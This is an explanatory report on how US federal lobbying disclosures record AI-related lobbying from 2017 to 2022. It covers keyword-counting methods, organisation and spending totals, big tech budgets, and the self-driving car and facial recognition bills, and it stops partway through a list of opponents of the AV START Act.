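# AI lobbying in Washington before ChatGPT, 2017–2022: what the federal disclosures show

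## How a lobbying report becomes a count of AI lobbying

Lobbying means trying to influence government decisions, and in Washington much of it is paid work. Companies, unions, universities, charities and trade groups (associations that lobby for many companies in an industry) employ their own lobbyists or hire firms to lobby for them. Federal law requires them to report this work every quarter, and anyone can read the reports online. Artificial intelligence appears in the reports well before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, it came up mostly in connection with self-driving cars, facial recognition, defence and research.

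The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), which Congress tightened in 2007, governs federal lobbying reports. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the reports through a shared electronic system and publish them in searchable databases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021). The two officials issue guidance but cannot write binding rules. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the law.

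No official body publishes a figure for AI lobbying. The available counts come from outside groups, chiefly OpenSecrets and Public Citizen, whose researchers search lobbying reports for particular words. Their totals depend on what the law requires people to disclose and which words the researchers choose.

### Who has to register

Under the LDA, a lobbyist is someone who does paid work for a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of that work time on lobbying over a three-month period. The client is the organisation that wants the lobbying, and a company with lobbyists on its own staff is its own client. A lobbying contact is a communication with a "covered official", a category that includes members of Congress and their staff, the President, White House staff and political appointees in the agencies, but generally not senior career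 civil servants.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) illustrates the test with an employee who spends a quarter of her time on one legislative issue. When she contacts her local congressman in June, her company does not have to register. In August her supervisor has her contact him again, and this second contact makes her a lobbyist. The company then has 45 days to register.

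Small spenders do not have to register. Throughout 2017–2022, a lobbying firm could skip registration for any client that paid it $3,000 or less a quarter for lobbying. For organisations with in-house lobbyists, the limit was $13,000 a quarter as of January 2017 (Children's Hospital Association, *Disclosure of Federal Lobbying Activities*, 2018). It rose to $14,000 on January 1, 2021 (Inside Political Law, *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000*, 2021). Once registered, an organisation must file every quarter until it ends its registration, even if it does no lobbying.

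### What a filing contains

A lobbying firm files one report per client each quarter, while an organisation with in-house lobbyists files one for itself. A company that has its own lobbyists and hires three firms can therefore appear in four reports for the same quarter.

| Field | What the filer enters | Use in a count of AI lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Who did the lobbying, and for whom | Gives the number of organisations |
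| Issue code | One or more broad subject categories, such as Defense or Transportation | Little, because no code stands for AI |
| Specific-issues text | A free description of the bills and topics under each code | The field in which filers name AI |
| Bodies contacted | The House, the Senate and any federal agencies | Shows where lobbyists went, but not which topic they raised there |
| Lobbyists | The people active under each code | Gives the number of lobbyists |
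| Earlier government posts | Covered positions that newly listed lobbyists held in the previous 20 years | None for the count itself |
| Money | One sum for the quarter: a firm's income from the client, or an organisation's own expenses | Covers every issue in the filing together |

The raw data are organized the same way. In one record from the U.S. Senate database, a block lists the lobbyists and the seven government bodies they contacted, including the Commerce and Defense departments and the National Security Council. The next block is filed under the code for the automotive industry.

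The dollar amounts are approximate by design. A filer with less than $5,000 to report only ticks a box, and anyone above that rounds to the nearest $10,000. In the House guidance's example, a firm with $5,700 of income reports $10,000. Organisations may also choose to use tax-law definitions, under which their totals can include lobbying of state governments. An organisation's expenses include its payments to outside firms, which report the same money again as income.

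The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checks the accuracy of a sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2022 Lobbying Disclosure* (2023), it drew 100 reports filed for the second half of 2021 and the first half of 2022 and asked the lobbyists for supporting documents. It estimated that 80 percent of reports had correctly rounded sums, 14 percent were off by less than $10,000 and 5 percent were off by more. Lobbyists could document all of their issue codes for 83 percent of reports and none of them for 13 percent. Because the sample was small, these estimates have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. The audit did not test the wording of the free text, where AI lobbying shows up.

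### Finding AI without an AI code

The official list of 79 issue codes, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, includes codes for tobacco, trucking and the gold standard but none for AI. Filers who lobbied on AI chose another category and mentioned AI in the specific-issues text, as Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) point out in *Generative Influence*. Two companies working on the same self-driving bill could reasonably choose different codes, one filing under Automotive Industry and the other under Science/Technology, and most filings under either code have nothing to do with AI. Researchers therefore use a keyword count, which is the number of filings, clients or lobbyists whose specific-issues text contains chosen words.

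OpenSecrets, a Washington nonprofit that tracks money in politics, was called the Center for Responsive Politics until it merged with the National Institute on Money in Politics in 2021. It turns the quarterly filings into yearly figures on how many people lobbied, which issue areas drew the most lobbyists and which organisations spent the most. Other researchers use these totals. For example, Tanglis and O'Grady use the OpenSecrets count of people who lobbied the federal government on any subject in 2022, which was 12,663, to calculate what share of them lobbied on AI. OpenSecrets reportedly searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" to produce its own AI counts. That description is second-hand, as are the OpenSecrets figures that other groups quote.

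Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that itself lobbies and wants Congress to regulate AI, has cast a wider net twice:

- Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, covered 2019 to 2023. Their search words included "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", and they then removed false matches.
- Tanglis and O'Grady covered 2020 to 2025. They looked for artificial intelligence and variants such as "A.I.", for autonomous vehicles and systems, and for data centres, plus a handful of other terms that included "large language model" and "facial recognition".

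The choice of list changes the result. For 2022, the earlier report gives 1,552 lobbyists hired and the later one 1,672. Tanglis and O'Grady attribute the higher figures for past years to their inclusion of data centres. They also merged some subsidiaries with their parents, counting Waymo's lobbying as Google's and Red Hat's as IBM's, which lowers the number of clients. Taken literally, the search term "(AI)" matches the abbreviation only where a filer has put it in brackets. This avoids many stray hits but would miss a filing that mentions "AI policy" and never spells the term out.

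Both of those 2022 figures are counts of lobbyist–client relationships. If Apple and Oracle hire the same lobbyist, to use Cheng and Tanglis's example, that person counts twice. Tanglis and O'Grady also publish a count of individual people, which is lower. In the yearly totals, each relationship counts once, whether AI came up in one quarter or in all four.

### A filing on self-driving cars

The count depends heavily on how filings are worded. The news organisation ProPublica has a database that gathers the filings from each lobbying engagement on one page. One page describes discussions with members of Congress about "legislation regarding autonomous vehicles (S. 1855; H.R. 3388)". The same filing lists "TNC solutions" for freight and on-demand travel (TNC, or transportation network company, is the official term for a ride-hailing service) and "district events". The lobbyists contacted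 the House, the Senate and the Department of Transportation. Some had worked for the House transportation committee, and the page also lists service as chief of staff to Representatives William and Dan Lipinski.

One of the two bill numbers is wrong. H.R. 3388 was the SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017. The matching Senate bill, AV START, was S. 1885, according to Bloomberg Government's *House, Senate Revive Self-Driving Car Bill Talks With Industry*. The filing instead lists S. 1855, a bill to let the Miami Nation of Indiana apply for acknowledgment, and ProPublica's page shows that bill's title under "Bills mentioned". Nothing in the filing's description concerns the Miami Nation, so the filer almost certainly typed a 5 for an 8.

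| Search term | Does it match the filing's description? |
|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence" or "AI" | No |
| "autonomous" | Yes |
| "autonomous vehicles" | Yes |
| "self-driving" | No |
| "AV START" or "SELF DRIVE" | No |
| "S. 1885" | No |
| "H.R. 3388" | Yes |

So a search for the two words that OpenSecrets reportedly used would miss the filing, while both of Public Citizen's lists would match it. Public Citizen's totals would still exclude it if it dates from the 115th Congress (January 2017 to January 2019), as the bill numbers imply, because Cheng and Tanglis begin with 2019 and Tanglis and O'Grady with 2020. The published counts therefore miss most lobbying on the self-driving bills of 2017 and 2018, unless the filer also wrote "AI".

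The total also depends on the unit counted. For this engagement, ProPublica lists a registration, five quarterly reports and a termination. If all five reports used the same wording, the engagement would add five to a count of quarterly filings, one to a count of clients, and one per lobbyist to a count of relationships. ProPublica warns that a lobbyist whose name is spelled two ways may appear twice, which would inflate the last count.

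### Errors in both directions

Keyword counts miss lobbying that filers describe vaguely. Tanglis and O'Grady expect any phrase search to undercount, and suggest that some entities that wrote "energy infrastructure" were lobbying on data centres. Keyword counts also miss AI lobbying that is reported only by bill number. The statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), calls for bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", but the House guidance says that some registrants give nothing else. It calls this inadequate because many bills are long and a client may care about a single provision. A company that lobbied for one AI clause in a large defence bill and listed only the bill would not appear in any of these counts.

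The filings also leave out other kinds of influence. An executive who speaks to officials but spends under 20 percent of working time on lobbying is not a lobbyist under the LDA, although a registered company must include the cost of the effort in its expenses. Communications that a federal contract requires do not count as lobbying contacts, which matters for companies already supplying an agency with technology, but pressing the agency for a new contract does count. A company can also leave some spending on ads that urge citizens to contact Congress out of its total. In the guidance's example, the company reports the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees.

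Some people who should file do not. GAO looked at 4,334 new registrations from mid-2021 to mid-2022 and found a report for the same quarter for 4,026 of them, or 93 percent. GAO is not required to look for lobbyists who never registered, so their number is unknown. It is also not required to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

Treating every mention alike causes the opposite error. A lobbyist who spent the whole quarter on an AI bill counts the same as one whose client listed "artificial intelligence" last among twenty topics. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the lobbyists in their data work on many issues besides AI. Another registration on ProPublica lists its subject as "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology". Every search for AI would find that registration, though it names no bill or position. Yet the narrowest search would miss the much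 more specific filing on autonomous vehicles.

False matches also inflate the totals. "Autonomous" can describe a region or an agency as well as a car, so Cheng and Tanglis had to clean their results, which required judgement.

These errors probably changed over time. In 2025, 90 percent of the lobbyists in Tanglis and O'Grady's data were counted because a filing mentioned AI by name. They also note that in earlier years AI was part of issues such as autonomous vehicles without being named. If a company lobbied on "automated driving" in 2018 and described the same work as "AI" in 2023, a search for "AI" would count it as a new entrant even though only its wording had changed. Such relabelling may explain part of any rise in a narrow keyword count, but the counts alone cannot show how much.

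## How many organisations and lobbyists named AI, and how 2023 differed

Between 158 and just over 300 organisations reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, depending on the count. Public Citizen's figures had barely changed in the preceding years, but every count rose sharply in 2023.

The lowest figure comes from OpenSecrets data published in TIME. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives 158 organisations for 2022 and 451 for 2023. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also relies on OpenSecrets but gives 460 for 2023, an increase of over 190 percent. That increase implies about 158 organisations in 2022, which matches TIME's figure. The small difference for 2023 may reflect late or amended filings.

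| Source | Main search words | Unit | 2022 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in Henshall | "AI", "artificial intelligence" | Organisations | 158 | 451 | 185% |
| OpenSecrets, in ABC News | The same | Organisations | About 158 (implied) | 460 | Over 190% |
| Cheng and Tanglis | AI, "autonomous", "facial recognition" | Clients | 272 | 566 | 108% |
| Cheng and Tanglis | The same | Lobbyist–client relationships | 1,552 | 3,410 | 120% |
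| Tanglis and O'Grady | AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centres | Clients | Just over 300 | – | – |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | The same | Lobbyist–client relationships | 1,672 | More than double | Over 100% |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | The same | Individual lobbyists | 1,332 | 2,210 | 66% |

### Why the 2022 figures differ

Most of the gap between 158 and 272 probably comes from Public Citizen's wider search, which also included organisations that wrote "autonomous vehicles" or "facial recognition" but never "AI".

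Tanglis and O'Grady's count is higher still, at just over 300, partly because their search included data centres. It is higher even though they merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies.

Data centres were a small part of the total in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who mentioned them that year, so removing all 68 would cut their count of individual lobbyists by about 5 percent at most. The two Public Citizen reports differ by 120 lobbyist–client relationships for 2022. Data centres alone could explain that difference only if those 68 lobbyists averaged almost two data-centre clients each, none of which also mentioned AI. Other changes in the search terms probably contributed.

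### Little change from 2019 to 2022

Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of clients stayed "relatively steady" from 2019 to 2022. In a later report, with data starting in 2020, Tanglis and O'Grady found the same for individual lobbyists. Their yearly figures are below, next to the OpenSecrets totals they quote for all federal lobbyists.

| Year | All federal lobbyists | Lobbyists who named AI issues | Change on previous year | Share of all lobbyists |
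|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11,530 | 1,311 | – | 11.4% |
| 2021 | 12,189 | 1,269 | −3% | 10.4% |
| 2022 | 12,663 | 1,332 | +5% | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 12,913 | 2,210 | +66% | 17.1% |
| 2024 | 13,028 | 3,101 | +40% | 23.8% |
| 2025 | 13,699 | 3,570 | +15% | 26.1% |

Before ChatGPT, about one federal lobbyist in ten already had at least one filing that mentioned AI or a related term. That share fell slightly between 2020 and 2022, because the total number of federal lobbyists rose by 10 percent while the number who named AI issues rose by less than 2 percent.

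The flat total seems to hide some turnover. Of the 451 organisations in OpenSecrets' 2023 count, 334 were new to the issue that year, according to Henshall. The other 117 were among the 158 that had named AI in 2022. The remaining 41 from 2022, about a quarter of that group, were no longer in the count. Some may have stopped lobbying on AI, and others may only have changed the wording of their reports.

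The level in 2017 and 2018 is unknown because Public Citizen's data do not go back that far and the press articles that relay OpenSecrets' figures begin with 2022. The plateau may not extend back to those years. Congress was working on the self-driving bills then, so a search that included "autonomous" might find more lobbying than in 2020, while a search for "AI" alone might find less.

### The jump in 2023

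The growth rates for 2023 range from 66 percent to over 190 percent, and much of the gap comes from different starting counts. OpenSecrets' count rose by 293 organisations, from 158 to 451, and Cheng and Tanglis's rose by 294, from 272 to 566. The increases are almost identical, but OpenSecrets' percentage is much larger because its count started from a smaller base.

The gap between Public Citizen's broad count and OpenSecrets' narrow one changed little, from 114 organisations in 2022 to 115 in 2023 (or 106, using the Associated Press figure). If the jump had been only a change of vocabulary, with companies switching from "autonomous vehicles" to "AI", the narrow count would have risen while the broad one stayed the same, shrinking the gap. Some of the match is luck, because the two groups search and sort clients differently and opposite errors could cancel out. A switch from "autonomous"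 or "facial recognition" to "AI" cannot explain the rise in Public Citizen's count, though a switch from words outside its list, such as "algorithms", could explain part of it.

The number of individual lobbyists grew more slowly than the number of relationships because the same people worked for more clients. In Tanglis and O'Grady's data, the average lobbyist who named AI issues did so for 1.3 clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. Clients' lobbying teams hardly changed in size. Cheng and Tanglis's totals work out to 5.7 lobbyists per client in 2022 and 6.0 in 2023, so nearly all of the growth came from additional clients.

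The increase was still at an early stage in the spring. *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (Izaguirre, 2023), a page of charts for the news service Politico Pro, shows that nearly 140 filers named AI in the first quarter of 2023. More than 30 filers first named it in that quarter or in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Politico's count of 140 cannot be compared directly with the 158 organisations of 2022, because a yearly count is normally higher than the count for any one quarter. An organisation that mentioned AI only in its fourth-quarter report, for example, would be in the 2023 total but not in Politico's count. Politico may also have searched or grouped the filings differently. If its method was close to OpenSecrets', roughly 310 of the 451 organisations in the 2023 total did not name AI until after March.

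AI lobbying of the White House also grew during 2023. Cheng and Tanglis counted 323 lobbyists in the first quarter whose filings named AI-related issues and listed the White House among the bodies contacted, and 931 in the fourth quarter.

Cheng and Tanglis link the surge to the spread of AI products and to President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave many federal agencies new tasks. The order was issued on October 30, 2023, so it can directly account only for lobbying in the last two months of the year. Their White House figures were already rising in earlier quarters, though some of those lobbyists may have been trying to shape the order. Congress had also held hearings on AI in May, and yearly totals cannot separate the effects of events only months apart.

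### New lobbyists, or the same ones with a new topic?

The number of lobbyists who named AI issues grew by 878 in 2023, while the total number of federal lobbyists grew by only 250. Most of the increase therefore probably came from people who were already lobbying and either took up AI or began to mention it. The totals do not prove this, because newcomers who named AI could have replaced lobbyists who left the profession.

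Accounts from Washington fit that reading. Two congressional staff members told Henshall they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that AI came up more often. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that anyone with a background in tech lobbying had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

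A keyword count rises when a lobbyist starts naming AI, whether the lobbyist is doing the same work under a more fashionable name or has shifted time to AI from other subjects.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* searched for more than 30 terms, including "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" and "internet of things". A client that replaced any of these with "AI" would have been in the data both before and after the change. Lobbying firms' income from filings with at least one of the terms still rose from roughly $30 million a year in 2019–2022 to nearly $100 million a year in 2023–2025, which makes relabelling less likely as the main cause of the increase.

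It does not rule out the possibility that existing lobbying clients raised the figures by adding AI to their topics. If a hospital group had paid the same firm for years to lobby on Medicare, and then added "AI in health care" to its topics, its entire fee would enter the total. The group would also appear as a new client in all the other counts. It would have started lobbying on AI, but perhaps for only a few hours a quarter.

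### Since 2023

Growth has continued, at a slower percentage rate. The Associated Press story gives 462 organisations for 2024, hardly more than in 2023, but it covers only part of the year because it appeared before the November election. *AI Lobby Expands*, citing the news site TechCrunch, gives more than 550 for the first half of 2024. For the full year, Tech Edition (2025) gives an OpenSecrets count of 648, up from 458 in 2023, a rise of 41 percent that the article misstates as 141 percent. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* reports that the Financial Times had counted more than 500 organisations for 2025 by July. With their wider search, Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000 clients and 6,110 lobbyist–client relationships for the whole of 2025, and just over a quarter of all federal lobbyists named AI issues that year. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company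 Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

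## Who lobbied and what they spent

Federal lobbying filings from 2017 to 2022 show how much an organisation spent on all its federal lobbying each quarter and whether AI was among its topics. They don't divide the spending by topic, so nobody can say how much went into AI lobbying.

A hypothetical company reports $1 million of lobbying across ten topics, one of them AI. A researcher who adds up the spending of "groups that lobbied on AI" has to include the whole $1 million, though AI accounted for only $100,000 if the company's lobbyists divided their time evenly, and may have accounted for a few thousand if they raised it at a single meeting. If the company drops AI from its list the next year but spends just as much, the researcher's total falls by $1 million.

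A widely quoted figure for 2023 includes lobbying on issues other than AI. According to Cheng and Tanglis, who took the number from a press report, OpenSecrets found that groups that lobbied on AI that year spent $957 million on federal lobbying "on all issues", or about $2.1 million for each of the 451 organisations it counted. The disclosures don't show what share of that spending went to lobbying on AI. A tenth would be about $96 million, and a hundredth would be under $10 million.

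Large organisations account for much of such totals. Cheng and Tanglis found that 15 of the 20 biggest spenders on federal lobbying named AI issues in 2023. The trade group America's Health Insurance Plans first named AI in the last quarter of 2022 or the first quarter of 2023. Izaguirre puts its lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2023 at $4.7 million, all of which would count toward the total even if the group had mentioned AI only once.

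### Totals for the large technology companies

Google spent just over $18 million on federal lobbying in 2017 and $21.2 million in 2018, then a company record, as Dave (2019), in *Google, Facebook spend big on U.S. lobbying amid policy battles*, reported for Reuters. Dave also gives figures for three other companies in those years. Later figures come from several outlets:

- 2019: The Business Standard's *Tech giants' lobby spending shows Washington's growing hostility* (2020) and, for Amazon, The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020).
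- 2020 and 2021: Swindells (2021), in *Revealed*, Fox Business' *Big tech companies using lobbyists to engage with Biden administration* and The Washington Times (2022).
- 2022: 9to5Mac (2023), which relays a CNBC report on the companies' disclosures.

| Total federal lobbying, $ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18.0 | 21.2 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
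| Facebook (Meta from 2021) | 11.5 | 12.6 | about 16.7 | 19.7 | – | 19.2 |
| Amazon | – | about 14.2 | 16.8 | 17.9 or 18.7 | – | 19.7 |
| Microsoft | 8.5 | 9.5 | – | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Apple | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.7 | about 6.5 | 9.4 |
| All five | – | about 64 | about 62 | 61–62 | – | 69 |

Figures marked "about" are calculated from other published numbers. Amazon's 2018 figure, for example, is a four-company total minus the other three companies' spending. Not all outlets count spending the same way. For Amazon in 2020, Swindells gives $18.7 million, using the filings and data from the Center for Responsive Politics (now OpenSecrets), while The Washington Times gives $17.86 million.

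The five companies together spent only slightly more in 2022 than in 2018, although Google's spending fell by about half while Facebook's rose by about half and Amazon's by almost 40 percent. Figures in Axios (2025) for the same companies add up to about $68 million in 2023, slightly less than in 2022. The number of organisations naming AI nearly tripled in 2023 by OpenSecrets' count, so the largest technology companies' budgets are a poor guide to how much attention AI was getting.

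They were also a small part of Washington lobbying. Swindells found that a wider group of 15 technology companies, including Intel, Oracle, IBM and Uber, spent $99 million in 2019 and $96.3 million in 2020. The 2020 figure was less than 3 percent of the $3.49 billion spent on all federal lobbying that year.

Google's lobbying spending may have fallen partly because its lobbying operation shrank. Swindells cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that the company had fired many of its lobbyists during government antitrust scrutiny. Daniel Auble of the Center for Responsive Politics suggested to Swindells that Google may have drawn too much attention as the biggest corporate spender.

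Google's reported totals may also leave out some costs. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* argues that Google's use of a subsidiary keeps its executives' lobbying out of the figures. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, received nearly $226 million in 2022, most of which counts as pay for disclosure purposes if stock awards are included. The watchdog estimates that one week of lobbying by Pichai would have added at least $4.3 million to that year's total, about 40 percent of what Google reported.

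### Privacy, antitrust and trade

AI was a minor topic in these companies' lobbying. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2018) for the third quarter lists 67 lines of topics under 15 issue codes. The only line that names AI is "AI principles", the last of five entries under Science/Technology. Three more lines, under Transportation, concern self-driving cars. The other 63 cover subjects such as online advertising, music licensing, data breaches, visas for skilled workers and tariffs on Chinese goods.

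Reporters who covered the record spending of 2018 pointed to subjects other than AI. Fortune's *Google Spent $21 Million Lobbying an Increasingly Tech-Nervous Washington in 2018* (2019) connected it with privacy breaches, Russian propaganda on social media and calls to break up the largest companies, and mentioned AI and autonomous vehicles only in a long list of Google's topics. According to Roll Call's *Google Still K Street's Top Tech Spender* (2018), Facebook's priorities that year included high-tech visas, government surveillance, tax, trade, privacy and a bill on online election advertising. The Business Standard attributed higher spending by Apple, Amazon and Microsoft in 2019 to accusations of unfair competition, privacy legislation and large government contracts.

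By 2020 the pandemic had added new lobbying topics. Tech Monitor, using the same data as Swindells, found that the bills the 15 companies lobbied on most included two Covid-19 relief bills, an immigration bill that would have removed country caps on employment green cards, and the annual defence authorisation bill. The Markup reported that Amazon was also pressing for faster approval of drone deliveries and for grants to help federal employees work from home.

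The 15 companies mentioned the defence bill 91 times in their reports, but a bill number can reveal little about why a company lobbied. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had an obvious interest because the bill banned the app from government devices. Tech Monitor suggests that Microsoft and Amazon cared about a disputed $10 billion cloud-computing contract, and that Facebook may have been watching President Trump's demand to repeal the law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. None of these interests was mainly about AI.

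Apple's 44 percent increase in 2022 coincided with a fight over antitrust legislation. Its filing listed eight lobbyists on antitrust issues, according to 9to5Mac.

Jane Chung, who lobbied on technology companies for Public Citizen, told Swindells that spending can indicate how much a company cares about legislation. That inference is reasonable for a company's lobbying as a whole or for a filer with one cause, but not for a single line among 67 in a filing.

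### Which organisations named AI

Organisations inside and outside the technology industry named AI in their lobbying filings before 2022. Google did so in its 2018 report. IBM almost certainly filed the report listed as the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2019), which covers part of 2018 and is signed by Christopher Padilla, then IBM's head of government affairs. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, appears to have filed another *Lobbying Report* (2019), judging by the address and the lobbyists' names.

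Outside the technology industry, General Motors named AI in its report for the last quarter of 2020 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2021). A year earlier, a lobbying firm named an AI bill in a report for a client that was evidently a university, since the report also covered student aid, research funding and agricultural experiment stations (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2020).

| Filer or client | Period | How AI appears | Issue codes in the report |
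|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Third quarter of 2018 | "AI principles" | 15 |
| IBM (probable) | 2018 | "AI" among emerging technologies, and a bill on AI | 9 |
| TechNet (probable) | Fourth quarter of 2018 | "Issues regarding artificial intelligence", and the same bill | 12 |
| A university (name uncertain) | Fourth quarter of 2019 | A bill on AI research and workforce | 5 |
| General Motors | Fourth quarter of 2020 | "Artificial intelligence", in a list of communications issues | 16 |

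These five reports prove that such organisations lobbied on AI, but they are too few to establish how common each type was. The prominence of AI also varied between reports. General Motors mentioned it once, between autonomous vehicles and the internet of things, in a report mostly about subjects such as fuel economy, taxes, trade and vehicle safety. The university listed AI research as one of a handful of science topics.

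Facial recognition vendors were a more specialised group. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Hill East Group, LLC on behalf of FaceFirst, Inc* shows that one vendor, FaceFirst, hired a firm whose filing mentioned a 2019 bill on commercial facial recognition. Vendors also worked through trade groups. Quartz's *The lobbyists set to fight a US ban on police facial recognition* identified four in 2020, including the Security Industry Association and the Identification Technology Association. The Security Industry Association's members included vendors such as NEC and IDEMIA, as well as Google, Facebook and the defence contractor Raytheon.

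Biometric Update's *Federal facial recognition regulation watch is on* (2020) reports WIRED's finding that mentions of facial recognition in lobbying filings more than quadrupled from 2018 to 2019. The mentions came not only from the technology's makers but also from representatives of retailers, chip makers and cruise ships.

Some of these groups spent very little. The Identification Technology Association paid its lobbying firm $10,000 in the last quarter of 2019, according to ProPublica. Google spent an average of about $5.5 million a quarter in the first nine months of 2018, based on Roll Call's figures. A count of organisations gives the two equal weight, while a dollar total gives Google about 550 times as much. Yet the association probably devoted a far larger share of its lobbying to facial recognition.

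Evidence on defence contractors is thinner. Raytheon's membership of a trade group does not show that the company itself named AI. The report that is probably IBM's discusses military cloud computing under the Defense code but mentions AI only under the computer industry code. Izaguirre found four defence filers among those that named AI in the first quarter of 2023, which suggests that some may have done so earlier.

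Technology accounted for 67 of the nearly 140 filers that quarter, universities and health care for 12 each, and financial services for 10. Many of the filers were new to the topic, so the mix in 2021 or early 2022 could have been quite different. For all of 2023, Cheng and Tanglis classed only 99 of 566 clients as technology companies, although their wider search and different categories explain some of the gap with Izaguirre's figures.

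### OpenAI's late arrival

OpenAI does not appear in the lobbying totals for 2017–2022. According to Axios, the company first lobbied in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year. Izaguirre noted that in June 2023 it still had not registered but planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist.

In 2023, its first year of reported lobbying, OpenAI spent about 2 percent as much as Google, which spent $12 million. OpenAI then spent $1.7 million in 2024, more than six times its 2023 total. It doesn't appear in the earlier records because it reported no federal lobbying, though its executives may still have spoken to officials.

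### Lobbying firms' income from AI work

Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, slightly more than the roughly $120 million its figures imply for 2019 to 2022 combined.

Bloomberg Government's 2025 estimate is less than a seventh of the $957 million that OpenSecrets gave for 2023, but AI lobbying did not shrink. Bloomberg Government counts only the fees clients pay to outside firms, not the spending organisations report for themselves. Google's 2018 report and General Motors' 2020 report would be left out, but the fee in the university's report would count. OpenSecrets' total covers everything the organisations spent on lobbying, including on their own staff. Adding the two kinds of figure would count the outside firms' fees twice.

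Bloomberg Government's narrower measure still has the attribution problem, because it counts a client's whole fee. It also depends on the choice of search terms, which include "smart glasses", "augmented reality" and "GPU" (a type of chip widely used for AI), but not "facial recognition". It would therefore miss a vendor's filing that mentioned only facial recognition.

Some of the money does not appear in the disclosures. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on messaging strategy. Bloomberg Government points out that nobody has to disclose those fees because Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne.

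Even estimates from the same organisation may not form a consistent series. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports a newer Bloomberg Government figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is higher than the record in the earlier analysis, $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government probably changed its search or its data between the two analyses, so the newer figure cannot simply be added to the series that began in 2019.

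## What the filings asked for: self-driving cars, facial recognition, defence and research

The main bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition failed between 2017 and 2022, while Congress enacted several AI measures on defence and research. Lobbying filings often name these bills, but a filer doesn't have to report whether the client was for or against them. Letters, public statements and press reports are better evidence of what the lobbyists wanted.

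### Self-driving cars

The federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers and set traffic laws. Self-driving cars blur that division because the vehicle is also the driver. By May 2018, 22 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on self-driving cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*.

Representative Robert Latta's SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) would have preempted state rules on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles, meaning that states could regulate these only with rules identical to federal law. States would have kept control of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic enforcement.

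Senator John Thune's AV START Act (S. 1885) began with a similar ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, which reached the full Senate on November 28, 2017, would instead have barred state rules on the subjects manufacturers would have to cover in safety reports (official summaries in GovInfo, *AV START Act*, 2017). This preemption would have ended once the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set standards for the vehicles.

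Both bills would also have let NHTSA exempt far more cars from existing safety standards. Some of those standards assume a human driver. For example, one requires a rear-view mirror, which a car that steers by sensors does not need. NHTSA could already exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year, and the bills would have raised that limit in stages.

| Exemptions per manufacturer | Existing law | SELF DRIVE Act | AV START Act |
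|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,500 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Second year | 2,500 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Third and fourth years, each | 2,500 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Four-year total | 10,000 | 275,000 | 215,000 |

A manufacturer would have had to show that an exempted car was at least as safe as the standard required. Only the House bill called for a public database of exempted vehicles and reports of their crashes. Both bills would have required companies to send the government reports on how they were handling safety, but officials could not have made companies wait for a review of those reports before putting a car on the road.

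Google reported lobbying on "Autonomous vehicle technology" in the first quarter of 2017, before either bill existed. Filings became more specific once the bills were public. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Waymo LLC* and *Lobbying by Lyft, Inc* both list the two bills by number.

Other sources show the positions missing from those records. Minott (2017) reported for National Journal that Ford, General Motors and Waymo lobbied for the House bill. In a March 2018 letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018), a large business association, a coalition expressed "strong support" for AV START and urged the Senate to pass it "as soon as possible".

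The opponents had different aims:

- Consumer Watchdog (2018) wanted the Senate to halt the bill until the government had defined performance criteria and manufacturers had shown that they met them. It argued that the technology still needed a human driver to monitor it at all times.
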